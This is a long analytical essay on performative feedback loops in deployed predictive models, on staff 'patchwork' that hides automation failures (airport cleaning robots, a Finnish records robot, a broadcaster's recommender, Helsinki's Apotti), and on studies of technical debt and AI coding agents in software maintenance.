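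In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, reported in the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. The largest fall, from 0.44 to 0.27, happened when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. That is a large effect from few changed records, and part of it may come from the simulation's allowance for neglect, which turned 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe into deaths. If about 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data from the same hospital, neglect changes roughly as many records as the prevented deaths do. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even without neglect, so neglect can't be the whole explanation.

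They also simulated a hidden loop, in which a hospital first uses a model that predicts kidney injury and later trains a new model to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths, so the records contain patients who looked very ill but survived. Of 404 deaths linked to kidney injury, 18 disappeared from the training data when 5% of correct warnings worked, and 185 when half did. The loop lowered the new model's specificity by 8% to 15%.

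Finally, Vaid and colleagues ran both models at once. Acting on one model's prediction changes a patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction out of date before anyone uses it. Each model made 23,053 predictions. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 of the two models' combined predictions became invalid; when they acted on 75%, 12,803 did. The share of all predictions that were both valid and correct fell by between 1% and 28%. The researchers suggest reissuing every relevant prediction after a change in treatment, though they note that collecting the new data would be expensive.

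### Training on records that AI wrote

Language models add another feedback loop because they write records that engineers may later use for training. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports the effects of training medical models on AI-generated data that no human has verified. Rare but critical findings, such as collapsed lungs, disappeared from the generated records, while the models' output remained falsely confident. Physicians who assessed the output without knowing its source found it clinically useless after two generations of this training.

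DAX Copilot, which drafts clinical notes, was trained on more than 10 million encounters between patients and clinicians, according to its product page, cited in *The new narrative medicine*. As such products draft more notes, later products may be trained on those notes. *Clinical Model Autophagy* argues that this could slowly erode the record of unusual illnesses, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't show that this has happened in a hospital.

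The effect of training on generated data depends on whether engineers keep the original data. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites experiments by Kazdan and colleagues in which repeatedly replacing real data with generated data made models collapse, while adding generated data to the real data could keep performance stable. It recommends keeping a permanent set of real examples out of training and testing each new model on it. For the distributor, this is another reason to keep the crews' original fault reports as well as the summaries.

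### How much of this has happened in practice

Nearly all the numbers above come from simulations. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, although there were reports of them in predictive policing. But Ensign and colleagues, and the Oakland study they built on, simulated policing software rather than following a police force that used it. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Vaid as saying that the hospital findings are "equally applicable" outside healthcare. The mechanism probably does apply elsewhere, but the percentages depend on assumptions about intensive care.

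Organizations use models in ways that could create these loops. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those with a low chance. The districts want the low predictions to turn out wrong, and when they do, students who looked likely to drop out appear in the next training data as graduates.

The lack of field evidence is only weakly reassuring, because most organizations don't keep the records that would reveal a loop. In the distributor's data, 20% of the transformers failed. Without a record of the inspections, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong, the equipment had improved or the crews had prevented failures.

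### Recording what staff do

The easiest remedy is to log every prediction and what, if anything, people did in response. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this, though they say hospitals would have to stop using models until they had a better way of delivering predictions. At the distributor, crews could also record each transformer's condition before they repair it. An engineer could then judge whether a badly corroded connector would have failed without the repair, although such judgements will sometimes be wrong.

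A log doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Vaid and colleagues gave the retrained model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, the model tended to rely too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. They also removed the patients whom staff had treated in response to a prediction, which helped but didn't fully restore performance. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false records. Dropping cases may have worked better there because only flagged patients had false records, while Vaid and colleagues' neglect rule also changed the records of unflagged patients. If the distributor dropped every inspected transformer from its training data, it would have no recent data on the most dangerous equipment.

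A causal model can use the log to estimate the risk under each possible action. For the transformers, it would predict a 40% risk without inspection and 20% with it, and the company would base its decision on the difference. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, retraining doesn't change a model that predicts what would happen without the system. By design, such a model doesn't predict what will happen while the system is in use, so engineers can't check it simply by counting failures.

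Causal estimates also need comparable cases that received different treatment. If crews inspect every high-risk transformer, the data contain no uninspected ones for comparison. If planners make exceptions, they may do so for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a crew member's report of a humming transformer. The inspected transformers would then have been in worse condition from the start, so inspection would seem less useful than it is.

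### The cost of leaving some cases alone

Random choice solves this problem. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) tests its methods on a partly simulated school that is more likely to help students with a low predicted chance of success. Every student has the same minimum chance of being helped and of not being helped, so the data always include both outcomes. Sculley and colleagues also suggest some randomization, or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence.

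Randomization takes only extra labour when a loop arises from where people look, because the distributor can send crews to some randomly chosen equipment that the model rates as safe. When a loop arises from prevention, randomization means withholding a useful action from some equipment. If the distributor leaves a random 50 of its 1,000 high-risk transformers uninspected, it should expect about 20 of them to fail instead of ten. The resulting estimate of the natural risk would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so it might not show that the risk is above the 30% threshold. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 uninspected transformers and cause about 74 extra failures.

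The company could avoid most of this harm when it has too few crews. If it can inspect only 800 of the 1,000 transformers this year and has no good reason to prefer some over others, it can draw lots for the 200 that wait. Two hundred would have gone uninspected anyway, and choosing them at random makes them a fair comparison group. The company should still inspect every transformer that supplies a hospital or people who depend on medical equipment at home, and draw lots only among the rest.

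Withholding a useful warning in a hospital can lead to a patient's death. Adam and colleagues also think clinicians wouldn't accept randomization, because two similar patients might get different predictions and staff would stop trusting the model. The case against randomizing is weaker before anyone knows whether the warnings help. A hospital that can't introduce a sepsis model everywhere at once could choose at random which wards get it first, then compare them with the wards still waiting. But this comparison only measures the effect during the rollout. Once the hospital has good evidence that the warnings save lives, it can't easily justify switching them off to check whether the estimate still holds.

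## What studies of repair work found

A log of predictions and responses covers only the work its designers expected staff to do. Staff also restart stalled machines, check results that look odd and answer colleagues' questions about the system, but they rarely record this work. Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods alongside them, have described some of it. Their studies are small and measure little, but they show who does the work an automated system fails to do, and whether anyone in charge finds out.

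### Older ideas about repair

Julian Orr studied photocopier technicians and found that they diagnosed faults together by telling "war stories", detailed accounts of difficult machines and how someone had fixed them. *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes similar talk among airport janitors, who complained about cleaning robots over their morning coffee. Managers who never hear these conversations miss a good source of information about how the machines fail.

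Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift argued that breakdown is a normal feature of technology, citing the saying that to invent the plane is to invent the plane crash. Steven Jackson proposed "broken world thinking", which starts from wear and decay instead of novelty and growth. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala's introduction to a 2025 special issue of *Science & Technology Studies*, explains that, on this view, constant repair moves the world forward more than inventions do. If so, an organization that budgets generously for building an AI component but treats its upkeep as an afterthought has its priorities backwards.

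Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims added that repair restores relationships as well as objects. Engineers who mend a bridge may also have to win back the public's trust in it. Henke and Sims distinguish repair that preserves the existing arrangement from repair that transforms it. If the distributor's planners lose faith in the fault-risk model, the company can preserve the arrangement by correcting the scores and reassuring the planners, or transform it by letting the planners overrule the ranking. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala point out that a transformation can benefit people without power or the people already in charge.

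### Filling the gap

Kang and Fox studied an airport in the US Rust Belt from June 2020 to February 2022. The airport used four autonomous floor-cleaning robots fitted with ultraviolet lights. The manufacturer supplied the robots for free and used the airport to test early versions of its software. When the robots arrived in March 2020, the pandemic had cut the cleaning staff from 79 to about ten. The researchers shadowed staff, interviewed managers and engineers, and held two workshops with 16 janitors.

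The robots stopped abruptly, spilled water and jerked back and forth when travellers passed on both sides. New signs blocked the routes they had mapped, and some passengers tried to ride them. Janitors had to leave their rounds to mop up, or radio one of the few trained supervisors. One janitor complained that the robots added "ten more minutes" to the routine.

The supervisor with the most training had a background in mechanical engineering. The airport's administrators gave him a checklist of 14 maintenance tasks, and he circled five that nobody had taught him. The manufacturer updated the robots' software remotely without telling him when. He and another supervisor pointed out four places where robots had strayed from their routes. The robots had torn the corners of rubber mats, hit a concession stand, nearly entered a shop and narrowly missed some bar stools. Both supervisors believed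 the robots strayed just after updates, but they couldn't check without the update dates.

The manufacturer's technician tended to visit on the supervisor's days off, so the supervisor parked each faulty robot in a corner and laid an unused scrubber over the part that needed attention. The scrubber served as a maintenance log that only he could read. If it had moved when he came back, somebody had looked at the robot.

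Sarah Fox and other researchers, who also studied sorting robots in recycling, call this kind of labour *patchwork*. It fills the gap between what an AI system is said to do and what it does. Better design could remove some of this work, such as mopping up after a leaking tank, but some of it requires judgement that the system lacks.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described patchwork of the second sort in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), their study of Sepsis Watch, a model used at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina to estimate emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Nurses watched the model's scores and phoned the emergency doctors about patients at risk. The calls needed tact because the doctors outranked the nurses, who could not fully explain the warnings. Elish and Watkins treat this diplomacy as repair, since the model had disrupted how nurses and doctors usually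 shared information. Another hospital that installed the same model without such nurses might get much less from it, although the model's measured accuracy would be the same.

### Work that nobody counts

Kang and Fox did not time the extra work at the airport, so the ten-minute figure is one person's estimate. Janitors made four rounds in an eight-hour shift, so ten minutes a shift would be about 2% of their working time, and ten minutes a round about 8%. Neither is likely to persuade a manager to hire someone, especially when each janitor had already taken on two or three extra tasks. But if 48 people each lose ten minutes a shift, they lose eight hours in total, equal to one unbudgeted full-time job.

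Researchers can count such work. Kang and Fox cite research on people who do small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the researchers included the unpaid time workers spent finding tasks, messaging clients and managing payments, average earnings were nearly 25% lower than earlier estimates.

One of the fullest accounts of uncounted work, *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, concerns a robot with no machine learning. Alastalo and Lehto followed a data team at one of Finland's 21 regional health and social care authorities, observing more than 70 of its weekly meetings between January 2022 and December 2024 and interviewing 13 people. In 2023 the authority bought a software robot that follows fixed rules, avoiding AI because of doubts about its legality. The case is a useful comparison with AI systems because the robot's problems cannot come from drift or bad training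 data.

Every Sunday, the robot emailed healthcare staff who had made incorrect or incomplete entries in patients' records and asked them to fix the entries. The authority interpreted data protection law as preventing it from sharing patients' details with the outside supplier, so the emails could not link to the faulty entries. Staff had to find them in a separate checklist, and often asked for help from the data team or the "main users", colleagues who support the record system alongside their ordinary jobs. One main user described the role as being the "robot's robot". When the robot stopped working, people sent the emails instead, and then answered messages from staff who wondered why the robot had stopped sending them.

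Some doctors refused to correct their entries, and the rules did not allow anyone else to do it. Temporary doctors had sometimes left before anyone found their mistakes. The head of the data team eventually wrote a sterner letter on the robot's behalf, after asking two senior managers for approval. The interviewees thought that the number of errors had not fallen much, though some units found the reminders helpful. Almost all the extra work was answering questions or sending reminders, so it would have looked like ordinary office work on a timesheet rather than part of running a robot.

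### How a system comes to look reliable

People who worked less closely with the Finnish robot thought better of it. A member of the data team told Alastalo and Lehto that people higher in the hierarchy knew less about how it worked in practice, and the researchers found that management often overlooked the extra work. But managers also valued the robot for a different reason, which was that it drew attention to accurate record-keeping, on which the authority's state funding depends. It had done this quite well. The two groups therefore disagreed about the robot's purpose as well as about the facts.

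One kind of repair at the airport made a failure harder to see. Janitors sometimes emptied a robot's water tank and removed its scrubbers so that it could keep moving and using its ultraviolet light. A passing administrator would have seen the robot crossing the floor as intended, although it was no longer picking up dirt. If the airport had judged the robots by hours of operation, they would have appeared to perform better after this change.

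Repairs can also quiet an argument about whether an organization should have the system at all. In *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box*, Carillon (2025) uses the term *patching* for targeted adjustments that solve the immediate problem and strengthen the system's legitimacy. From May 2022 to June 2023, Carillon spent one or two days a week at RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, assisting the head of the department building a system to recommend news articles.

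The system broke down four times. A missing software update took two days to fix, and the accidental loss of some code took five. The other two repairs took months because they concerned what the system should recommend. The system's first version did not factor in an article's age, and kept promoting the launch of a Covid-19 app long after the pandemic had subsided. Later, RTBF published articles about a journalist who had died by suicide at its headquarters. Alongside them, the system recommended only articles about workplace abuse and employees' well-being, which seemed to imply that RTBF was to blame. RTBF temporarily switched the system off.

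To deal with the outdated recommendations, staff labelled a sample of articles by how long each would stay relevant, from 24 hours to indefinitely, and the team trained a second algorithm on the labels. After the articles about the journalist, the team added rules for sensitive topics, a series of checks that each article had to pass, and a way for editors to mark an article as unsuitable for recommendation.

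The project's managers also used the repairs to win over the editors, who had seen the system as a threat and largely stayed away while it was being built. The managers set up a committee where editors could raise problems and propose rules, but did not invite discussion of whether an algorithm should help choose the news. Opposition faded, and editors began to ask for the system's data and suggest refinements. By the end of the fieldwork, people in the department seldom discussed the system.

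Carillon describes this as the closing of a black box, after which people use a system's output without asking how it arises. It can also be seen more favorably, because the editors gained a place to take complaints and a way to block a bad recommendation, which increased RTBF's capacity for both oversight and correction. In a discussion after the second serious failure, an editor pointed out that a reader who opened articles about one political party might be shown more and more of them, which could breach RTBF's duty of neutrality during an election. People may stop bringing such cases to the committee once the system has become routine.

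### Warnings that do not arrive

The Finnish robot sent no alert when it failed, so the head of the data team checked it by hand. When she went on holiday, an outage went unnoticed for weeks. This did not affect patients' treatment, because the robot only sent reminders. A similar outage would matter more in the program that checks the distributor's demand forecasts every night.

Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* reports on four workshops in March 2023, where 25 physicians in Helsinki discussed a health records platform called Apotti. Apotti is not a learned model, but it runs on software from Epic, the supplier of the sepsis model that many US hospitals adopted. The physicians reported faults in Apotti, and some then gave up. They said that it broke patients' histories into fragments, so that they had to click past a note about a changed nappy to find a cardiologist's instructions.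 They also rearranged the screens for new colleagues. One said that 20 tabs were visible but his unit used only four, so he hid the rest and hoped that the next update would not undo his work.

One physician said that a request for a change could wait a year for a reply. Another said that of a set of important proposals made two years earlier, one had finally come through, and Apotti now filled in the location code on death certificates, which was about 15 digits long and had always been the same. Support staff often replied that a fault lay in Epic's software and that they could not change it. Some physicians no longer had the energy to write requests, or had heard that the backlog was already too long. A drop in new requests could therefore have been mistaken for a sign that Apotti was improving.

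These cases suggest how an organization can lose track of a system's failures. Staff compensate for them because the floor is wet or the patient is waiting. This extra work is not part of anyone's job, so nobody budgets for it. Because the service continues, the system looks more reliable than it is, and managers see little reason to question it. At the distributor, control-room operators might learn to phone the crew whenever the language model's summary seems to lack detail. The summaries would then cause few incidents, and the company might decide that it needs fewer operators.

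The evidence is weakest for the effect on managers, because none of these studies followed a particular decision and showed that better information would have changed it. At the airport, information about the failures was already available. A stalled robot flashed a red light in the baggage hall, and the robots' software alerted the manufacturer's technician. The administrators still kept deploying the robots during the day, when the terminal was busiest, partly to reassure passengers that it was safe to travel. In Helsinki, a 2021 survey had already recorded the physicians' dissatisfaction. The share who agreed that information systems help to improve the quality of care had fallen from 44% before Apotti to less than 10% after it. Helsinki lacked the ability to correct the system, because the local company could not change the parts that belonged to Epic.

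Whether complaints lead to changes also depends on who makes them. RTBF's editors could damage the project by opposing it, and they got changes within two or three months. The airport's janitors suggested an app for redirecting the robots, or an employee dedicated to looking after them. Nearly two years into the trial, the janitors were still reporting sudden stops and spilled water every day.

### Whether the trouble fades

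Managers often expect these problems to pass. In October 2020, the head of the Apotti company said the benefits might become visible only after years of use. Some evidence supports this expectation. Most of the Finnish robot's technical failures happened soon after it started work, and at RTBF the dramatic breakdowns gave way to routine upkeep, such as coping with new versions of phone and computer operating systems.

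Other difficulties did not improve with practice. Alastalo and Lehto call them *frictions*, to distinguish them from breakdowns. A technician can fix a breakdown, such as emails stuck in an outbox, but nobody on the data team could change data protection law, the authority's budget or the standing of doctors. Inexperience is also a poor explanation for the complaints made in the Helsinki workshops. Apotti had been in service for more than four years when they took place. Of the 24 physicians whose details were not lost to a technical fault, 21 had used it for over a year, and some participants had advanced degrees in computer science.

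An update can also return staff to the conditions of the early months, as the airport's supervisors believed. Staff have to start again more often with AI components than with the Finnish robot, because engineers retrain the components, suppliers replace them and the data change over time.

The silence about RTBF's recommender is harder to interpret. The system may have been working well, or people may have stopped looking closely because generative AI was taking up their attention after ChatGPT appeared. An organization could find out by timing the extra work in a system's first month and again after six, 12 and 24 months. None of these researchers did this, so their studies don't show how quickly the work declines or where it levels off.

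### How far small case studies generalize

Researchers tend to notice systems that cause trouble. Alastalo and Lehto, for example, began to study the Finnish robot because the data team kept talking about its failures. The airport was also an unusually hard case because it had early software and a small workforce during a pandemic. A mature product in a fully staffed building would probably need less help.

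The choice of participants also matters. Before the Helsinki workshops, 18 physicians described their attitude to Apotti as negative, five as neutral and one as positive. Ruckenstein tried to recruit supporters, but many who had promised to come did not. At RTBF, by contrast, most of the evidence came from people who favoured the project. Both groups described serious faults and the work of getting round them, so the finding does not depend on critics, although the size of the reported effect might. Some Helsinki physicians said they now saw seven patients a day instead of nine, but they had no official figures to support this.

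Alastalo and Lehto cite research in which 30% to 50% of software robot deployments failed and up to 75% of organizations did not get the full benefit. These figures don't measure hours of unrecorded work, and even a successful project can depend on a lot of patching.

The cases therefore show that staff can hide a system's failures by coping with them, in workplaces as different as an airport and a broadcaster, but they don't show how often this happens. Two of the systems contained no learned model, which suggests that AI is not the root of the problem, though it adds causes of its own. A manager can check for the problem in a particular organization by spending a shift with the people who use the system and asking what they do when it is wrong.

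### A debt to repay or work without end

Ward Cunningham's debt metaphor implies that upkeep results from an earlier shortcut, as interest results from a loan, and that a team can end it by fixing the shortcut. Jackson's broken world thinking implies that upkeep never ends, because the world is always breaking.

The automatic location code on Helsinki's death certificates supports the debt view, because a small change ended a pointless chore for every physician who fills in the form. The airport's supervisors could likewise have stopped guessing about updates if the manufacturer had sent them the dates. The debt view also lets a manager calculate whether a redesign is worthwhile. Suppose patchwork takes the distributor's staff eight hours a day, and a 400-hour redesign would remove six of them. The redesign would save as much time as it took in about 67 working days. Someone who regards constant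 repair as natural might never do this calculation, and might accept a supplier's bad design as unavoidable.

The best evidence for the repair view comes from people who look after data. In *Maintaining and Repairing the Cancer Registries' Regime of Knowing*, Lambotte and Martin-Scholz studied two French cancer registries between 2019 and 2021, mainly by conducting interviews and shadowing staff. They did not examine an AI component, but France's national AI strategy depends on making this kind of health data available to developers.

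French registries can't use social security numbers to link records from different sources, so their investigators match patients by name, date of birth and address. But patients move house or change their names when they marry, and villages merge and get a new official code. If a woman who had breast cancer in 1990 has it again in 2017, staff compare the types of tumour cell to decide whether to record a new cancer or a recurrence. Better software could help with some of this work, but staff would still have to do it even if the software had been built without shortcuts or were rewritten.

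Access to the data also needs upkeep. In 2020, French health insurers imposed savings of €170 million on medical laboratories. The laboratories responded with a partial strike, which cut off the registries' data. They then began to merge into larger groups, and the registries had to negotiate again with these groups. Meanwhile, an investigator went through binders of laboratory reports at a hospital and copied the relevant ones with a portable scanner. Someone who later trained a model on the registry would see the complete table but not the work done to fill it.

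The registries' skill is easy to overlook for the same reason. One of their physicians told Lambotte and Martin-Scholz about a journal article that used France's national health database instead of registry data. According to the physician, the article reported that laboratories had confirmed 89% of cancers by examining tissue, although the database doesn't contain that information. The registries knew the figure had no basis because they collect that information themselves.

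Another weakness of the debt comparison is that the people who choose a shortcut may not be the ones who do the extra work it creates. Cunningham's programmers took the shortcut and were themselves slowed by it later. At the airport, administrators accepted the free robots, and janitors spent extra time dealing with them. Ruckenstein takes up the researcher David Ribes's question about at whose expense people carry out repairs. Managers who do none of the extra work have little reason to fix its cause, so it may help to charge the extra hours to the department that chose the system.

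Organizations usually have both kinds of work, and can begin to separate them by asking whether a single change would end a task for good, though the answer isn't always clear. RTBF's second algorithm dealt with the outdated recommendations, as the debt view would predict. But it learned how long news stays relevant from labels that people assigned by hand, and when the news changes, somebody will have to label more articles.

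## Technical debt measured in code, and AI as maintainer

Programmers often leave comments in their code about shortcuts they know they have taken. If one of the distributor's engineers types a list of substations into the forecaster's code instead of having the code load it from the equipment database, she may add the comment "TODO: load from database". Researchers call such comments *self-admitted technical debt*. Open-source projects publish every past version of their code, so researchers can count these comments and measure how long each one stays in the code.

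### How researchers count admitted debt

Searching for words such as "TODO" misses many comments in which developers admit technical debt. One developer, for example, admitted that a setting was a guess by writing "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer". Many studies therefore use a text classifier trained on hand-labelled comments. The simplest measure is *density*, the share of all comments in which developers admit debt.

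Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types*, checked a classifier of this kind on seven frameworks for building neural networks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. They agreed with 81% of the comments it had flagged. To estimate how many it had missed, they read 100 random comments and found one that it had missed. Scaled up to all 318,044 comments, this suggests that the classifier finds 85% of admitted debt. Because the estimate rests on a single comment, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

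To find out how long debt lasts, researchers use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. The difficulty is that some debt is still there when the study ends. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the share of debt that survives beyond time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the number of comments that developers remove at time *t*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ is the number still under observation just before, and the product covers all removals up to *t*.

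Suppose researchers follow ten debt comments in the distributor's code. Engineers remove one after 100 days, which leaves 90%. Three others are only 200 days old when the study ends, so they drop out of the count at that age. Engineers remove two of the remaining six after 300 days. The estimated share that lasts more than 300 days is 0.9 × (1 − 2/6) = 60%. Counting the three young comments as survivors would give 70%, and excluding them from the start would give 57%.

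### Machine-learning projects compared with other software

*An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 other projects, all written in Python. Developers admitted technical debt in 1.87% of comments in the machine-learning projects, about twice the 0.93% in the others. Projects for self-driving cars had the highest rate, at 3.2%.

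Debt also appeared sooner in machine-learning projects, after a median of 10 days, compared with 1,405 days in other projects. After a year, about 36% of the machine-learning files were still free of admitted debt, compared with at least 90% of the other files.

Developers of machine-learning projects also seemed to remove debt faster, after a median of 1.1 years compared with 4.1 in other projects. But the survival curves show that 89% of the debt in machine-learning projects lasted more than two years, so the median of 1.1 years must cover only the comments that developers did remove. The two medians are also close to the typical ages of the projects, 1.15 and 4.16 years, and a comment can't be older than its project. In 52% of the removals from machine-learning code, the whole file disappeared, so some of those developers had probably abandoned an experiment rather than fixed the debt.

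The higher density most likely comes from how often machine-learning developers rewrite their code while they look for a model that works. Bhatia and colleagues found much more rewriting in the machine-learning projects, although the code was less complex and each change touched about as many files. The longest-lasting debt tended to come from large changes that affected many files. It was also in simpler files than the debt that developers removed quickly, perhaps because they thought the simple files could wait.

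Bhatia and colleagues also sorted a sample of the comments by type. The largest groups concerned missing or unfinished features (36%) and poor code (30%). Another 12% concerned *configuration debt*, settings that somebody had guessed or failed to record. The standard classification for ordinary software did not include this type. For the distributor's forecaster, an example could be a comment that nobody has tried training it on more than one winter of data.

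### Software built on language models

In January 2026, Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the study with 159 projects built on or around language models, 159 of Bhatia and colleagues' machine-learning projects, and 159 other projects.

| | Language-model projects | Machine-learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first admitted debt | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
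| Median days that debt lasts | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of all admitted debt removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of files' first debts removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The density in machine-learning projects was now only 1.27 times that in other software, down from twice. The ratio fell because the density more than tripled in other software while it more than doubled in machine-learning projects. This doesn't fit the suggestion by Selvanayagam and colleagues that AI development has matured, which should have lowered the density in machine-learning projects. The older sample of other software also had about 4,700 comments per project, compared with about 760 in the newer one, so differences in counting and sampling could easily account for the change.

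Language-model projects went 492 days before their first admitted debt, more than twice as long as machine-learning projects. This may be because they had better tools or because they are younger. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that individual machine-learning files stayed free of debt for a median of 441 days, while Bhatia and colleagues had earlier found 10 days in a sample that included the same projects. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the increase to the projects being four years older. If age can change the result this much, we can learn little about how developers work by comparing young projects with old ones.

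Developers of language-model projects removed the first debt in a file only 4.2% of the time. This would matter a lot to the distributor, because a shortcut in a new file would be effectively permanent. The problem would not be specific to AI, though, since the figure for ordinary software is the same.

The published totals also cast doubt on the 4.2% figure. Selvanayagam and colleagues detected 14,805 debts across 10,359 files in the ordinary projects. If developers removed only 432 of the 10,359 first debts, removing every other debt would still bring the total to only 33%, well short of the 55.8% reported. The two removal rates must be based on different definitions of removal, perhaps in how they treat deleted files. Early debt may well last longer, but 4.2% is not a safe estimate of how much of it developers remove.

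Selvanayagam and colleagues identified three new types of debt, which together made up 32 of the 143 comments they could classify:

- **Model dependency debt** (16 comments) waits for someone else to update a piece of software. One comment reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a library for running models.
- **Model-stack workaround debt** (nine comments) makes up for something missing or broken in an outside model or the software around it, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into the units that a model reads.
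- **Performance optimization debt** (seven comments) puts off work to make a model run faster on particular hardware, which often needs skills that the team doesn't have.

The first two types are more worrying for an infrastructure operator because its own staff can't always fix them. Sometimes they can only watch for the update and then remember to remove the workaround. Code for running and monitoring models in service, which operators depend on, contained 30% of the debt, and code for evaluating models contained 8%.

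Fixing bugs can create technical debt. *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Recupito, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) traced 185 debts in neural-network projects back to the changes that introduced them. Developers had added 64 while building features and 55 while fixing bugs. Debt related to training and hardware had lasted longest. The sample included only debt that was still present, so it can't show how quickly developers removed other debt.

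### What the comments leave out

Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the comments that the classifier had flagged as debt and found that 44% were false positives. Removing the same share from the total would cut the density in language-model projects from 3.95% to about 2.2%. They checked only language-model projects, so the comparison with other software is valid only if the classifier has a similar false-positive rate there. If 30% of the flagged comments in ordinary software were false positives, the density there would be about 2.3%, and the difference between the two groups would disappear.

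A larger problem is that developers can only admit debt they know about. Nobody wrote a comment saying that the distributor's crew scheduler relied on the forecasts being 10 MW too low, or that the purchasing team had built a spreadsheet that used the risk scores. Sculley and colleagues' central claim was that the worst debt in learned systems lies in such dependencies between parts. Comment counts are not evidence for or against this. A high count may also be a good sign, because careful teams write down shortcuts that careless teams don't notice.

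Interviews and observation reveal some of what comments miss. In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, Wolf and Paine (2020) describe a developer at a large technology company who could not get a teammate's code to run. He spent several days trying everything he could think of and searching online forums. His search ended when a colleague in the same room mentioned that the latest release of Keras, one of the frameworks in Liu and colleagues' study, had caused many problems of this kind.

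Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for uses such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. The engineers repeatedly collected and labelled data, experimented, evaluated each model through several stages of release, and monitored deployed models for a decline in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) adds that engineers take turns on call to investigate alerts about data quality, and add failures from live use to the test data for the next version. Most of this work recurs however clean the code is, and a count of "TODO" comments would not include it.

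The projects in these studies also differ from the systems that run a power grid. All the code is public, some of it is teaching material, and volunteers can leave a project without causing a power outage. A utility would normally have stricter testing, but also equipment and contracts that last for decades, so its technical debt could be lower or much older. It could check by running the same classifier on its own code and having an engineer read a sample of the results.

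### The case for AI as maintainer

AI can now do much of this upkeep. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programmers use agents to move old code to new systems, write tests and investigate incidents.

The best argument for using AI agents is that a lot of maintenance goes undone because it is tedious rather than difficult. An agent could check every night whether the accelerate library has been updated, remove the workaround when it has, and run the tests. It could check the models in use against suppliers' retirement lists. It could retrain the fault-risk model 80 times, leaving out one input each time, or replay a year of demand through the scheduler before every release. The simple files where Bhatia and colleagues found the longest-lasting debt are a natural place to start, since developers seem to ignore them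 in favour of other work.

Agents could also help with oversight. If an alarm about the demand forecasts goes off at three in the morning, an agent could compare the forecasts with recent meter readings, find that the two began to differ when the new metering system started, and have a short report ready when the engineer arrives. A small utility that can't afford a night shift of data scientists would gain more from this than a large technology company.

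Evidence from earlier, simpler tools gives some support. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites small experiments in which tools that suggest lines of code raised productivity by 21% to 56%, and field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco with gains of 22% to 36%. But an estimate for whole projects, based on the number of changes that maintainers accepted, was only 6.5%. Finishing a task sooner speeds up a project less if the work then waits for review. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which tools from early 2025 did not help experienced open-source developers work faster.

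In another study that He and colleagues cite, maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes proposed with the coding agent Claude Code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed accepted changes for 90 days, drawing on 33,596 proposals from five commercial agents and 4,027 from people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and upkeep, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A company that chooses its agent carefully may therefore avoid some of the problems that people blame on AI-written code in general. But 90 days is short for infrastructure, where a fault in code that handles winter peaks may not matter until the next winter.

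### What happened when projects adopted a coding agent

He et al. made one of the most careful attempts to measure the longer-term effects. They studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared the change in each project with the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

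In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared by the third month. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 42%. Neither fell back during the six months the study tracked after adoption.

Most of the increase came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues allowed for size, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The adjusted results are less damning than the headline figures, but the projects still have more code to maintain.

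More complex code then slowed the projects down. He et al. estimate that a 42% rise in complexity would cut the code a project adds the following month by about 22%. Complexity would have had to increase about threefold to explain why the whole gain vanished. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Projects did remain faster in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings, a sign that they were using it.

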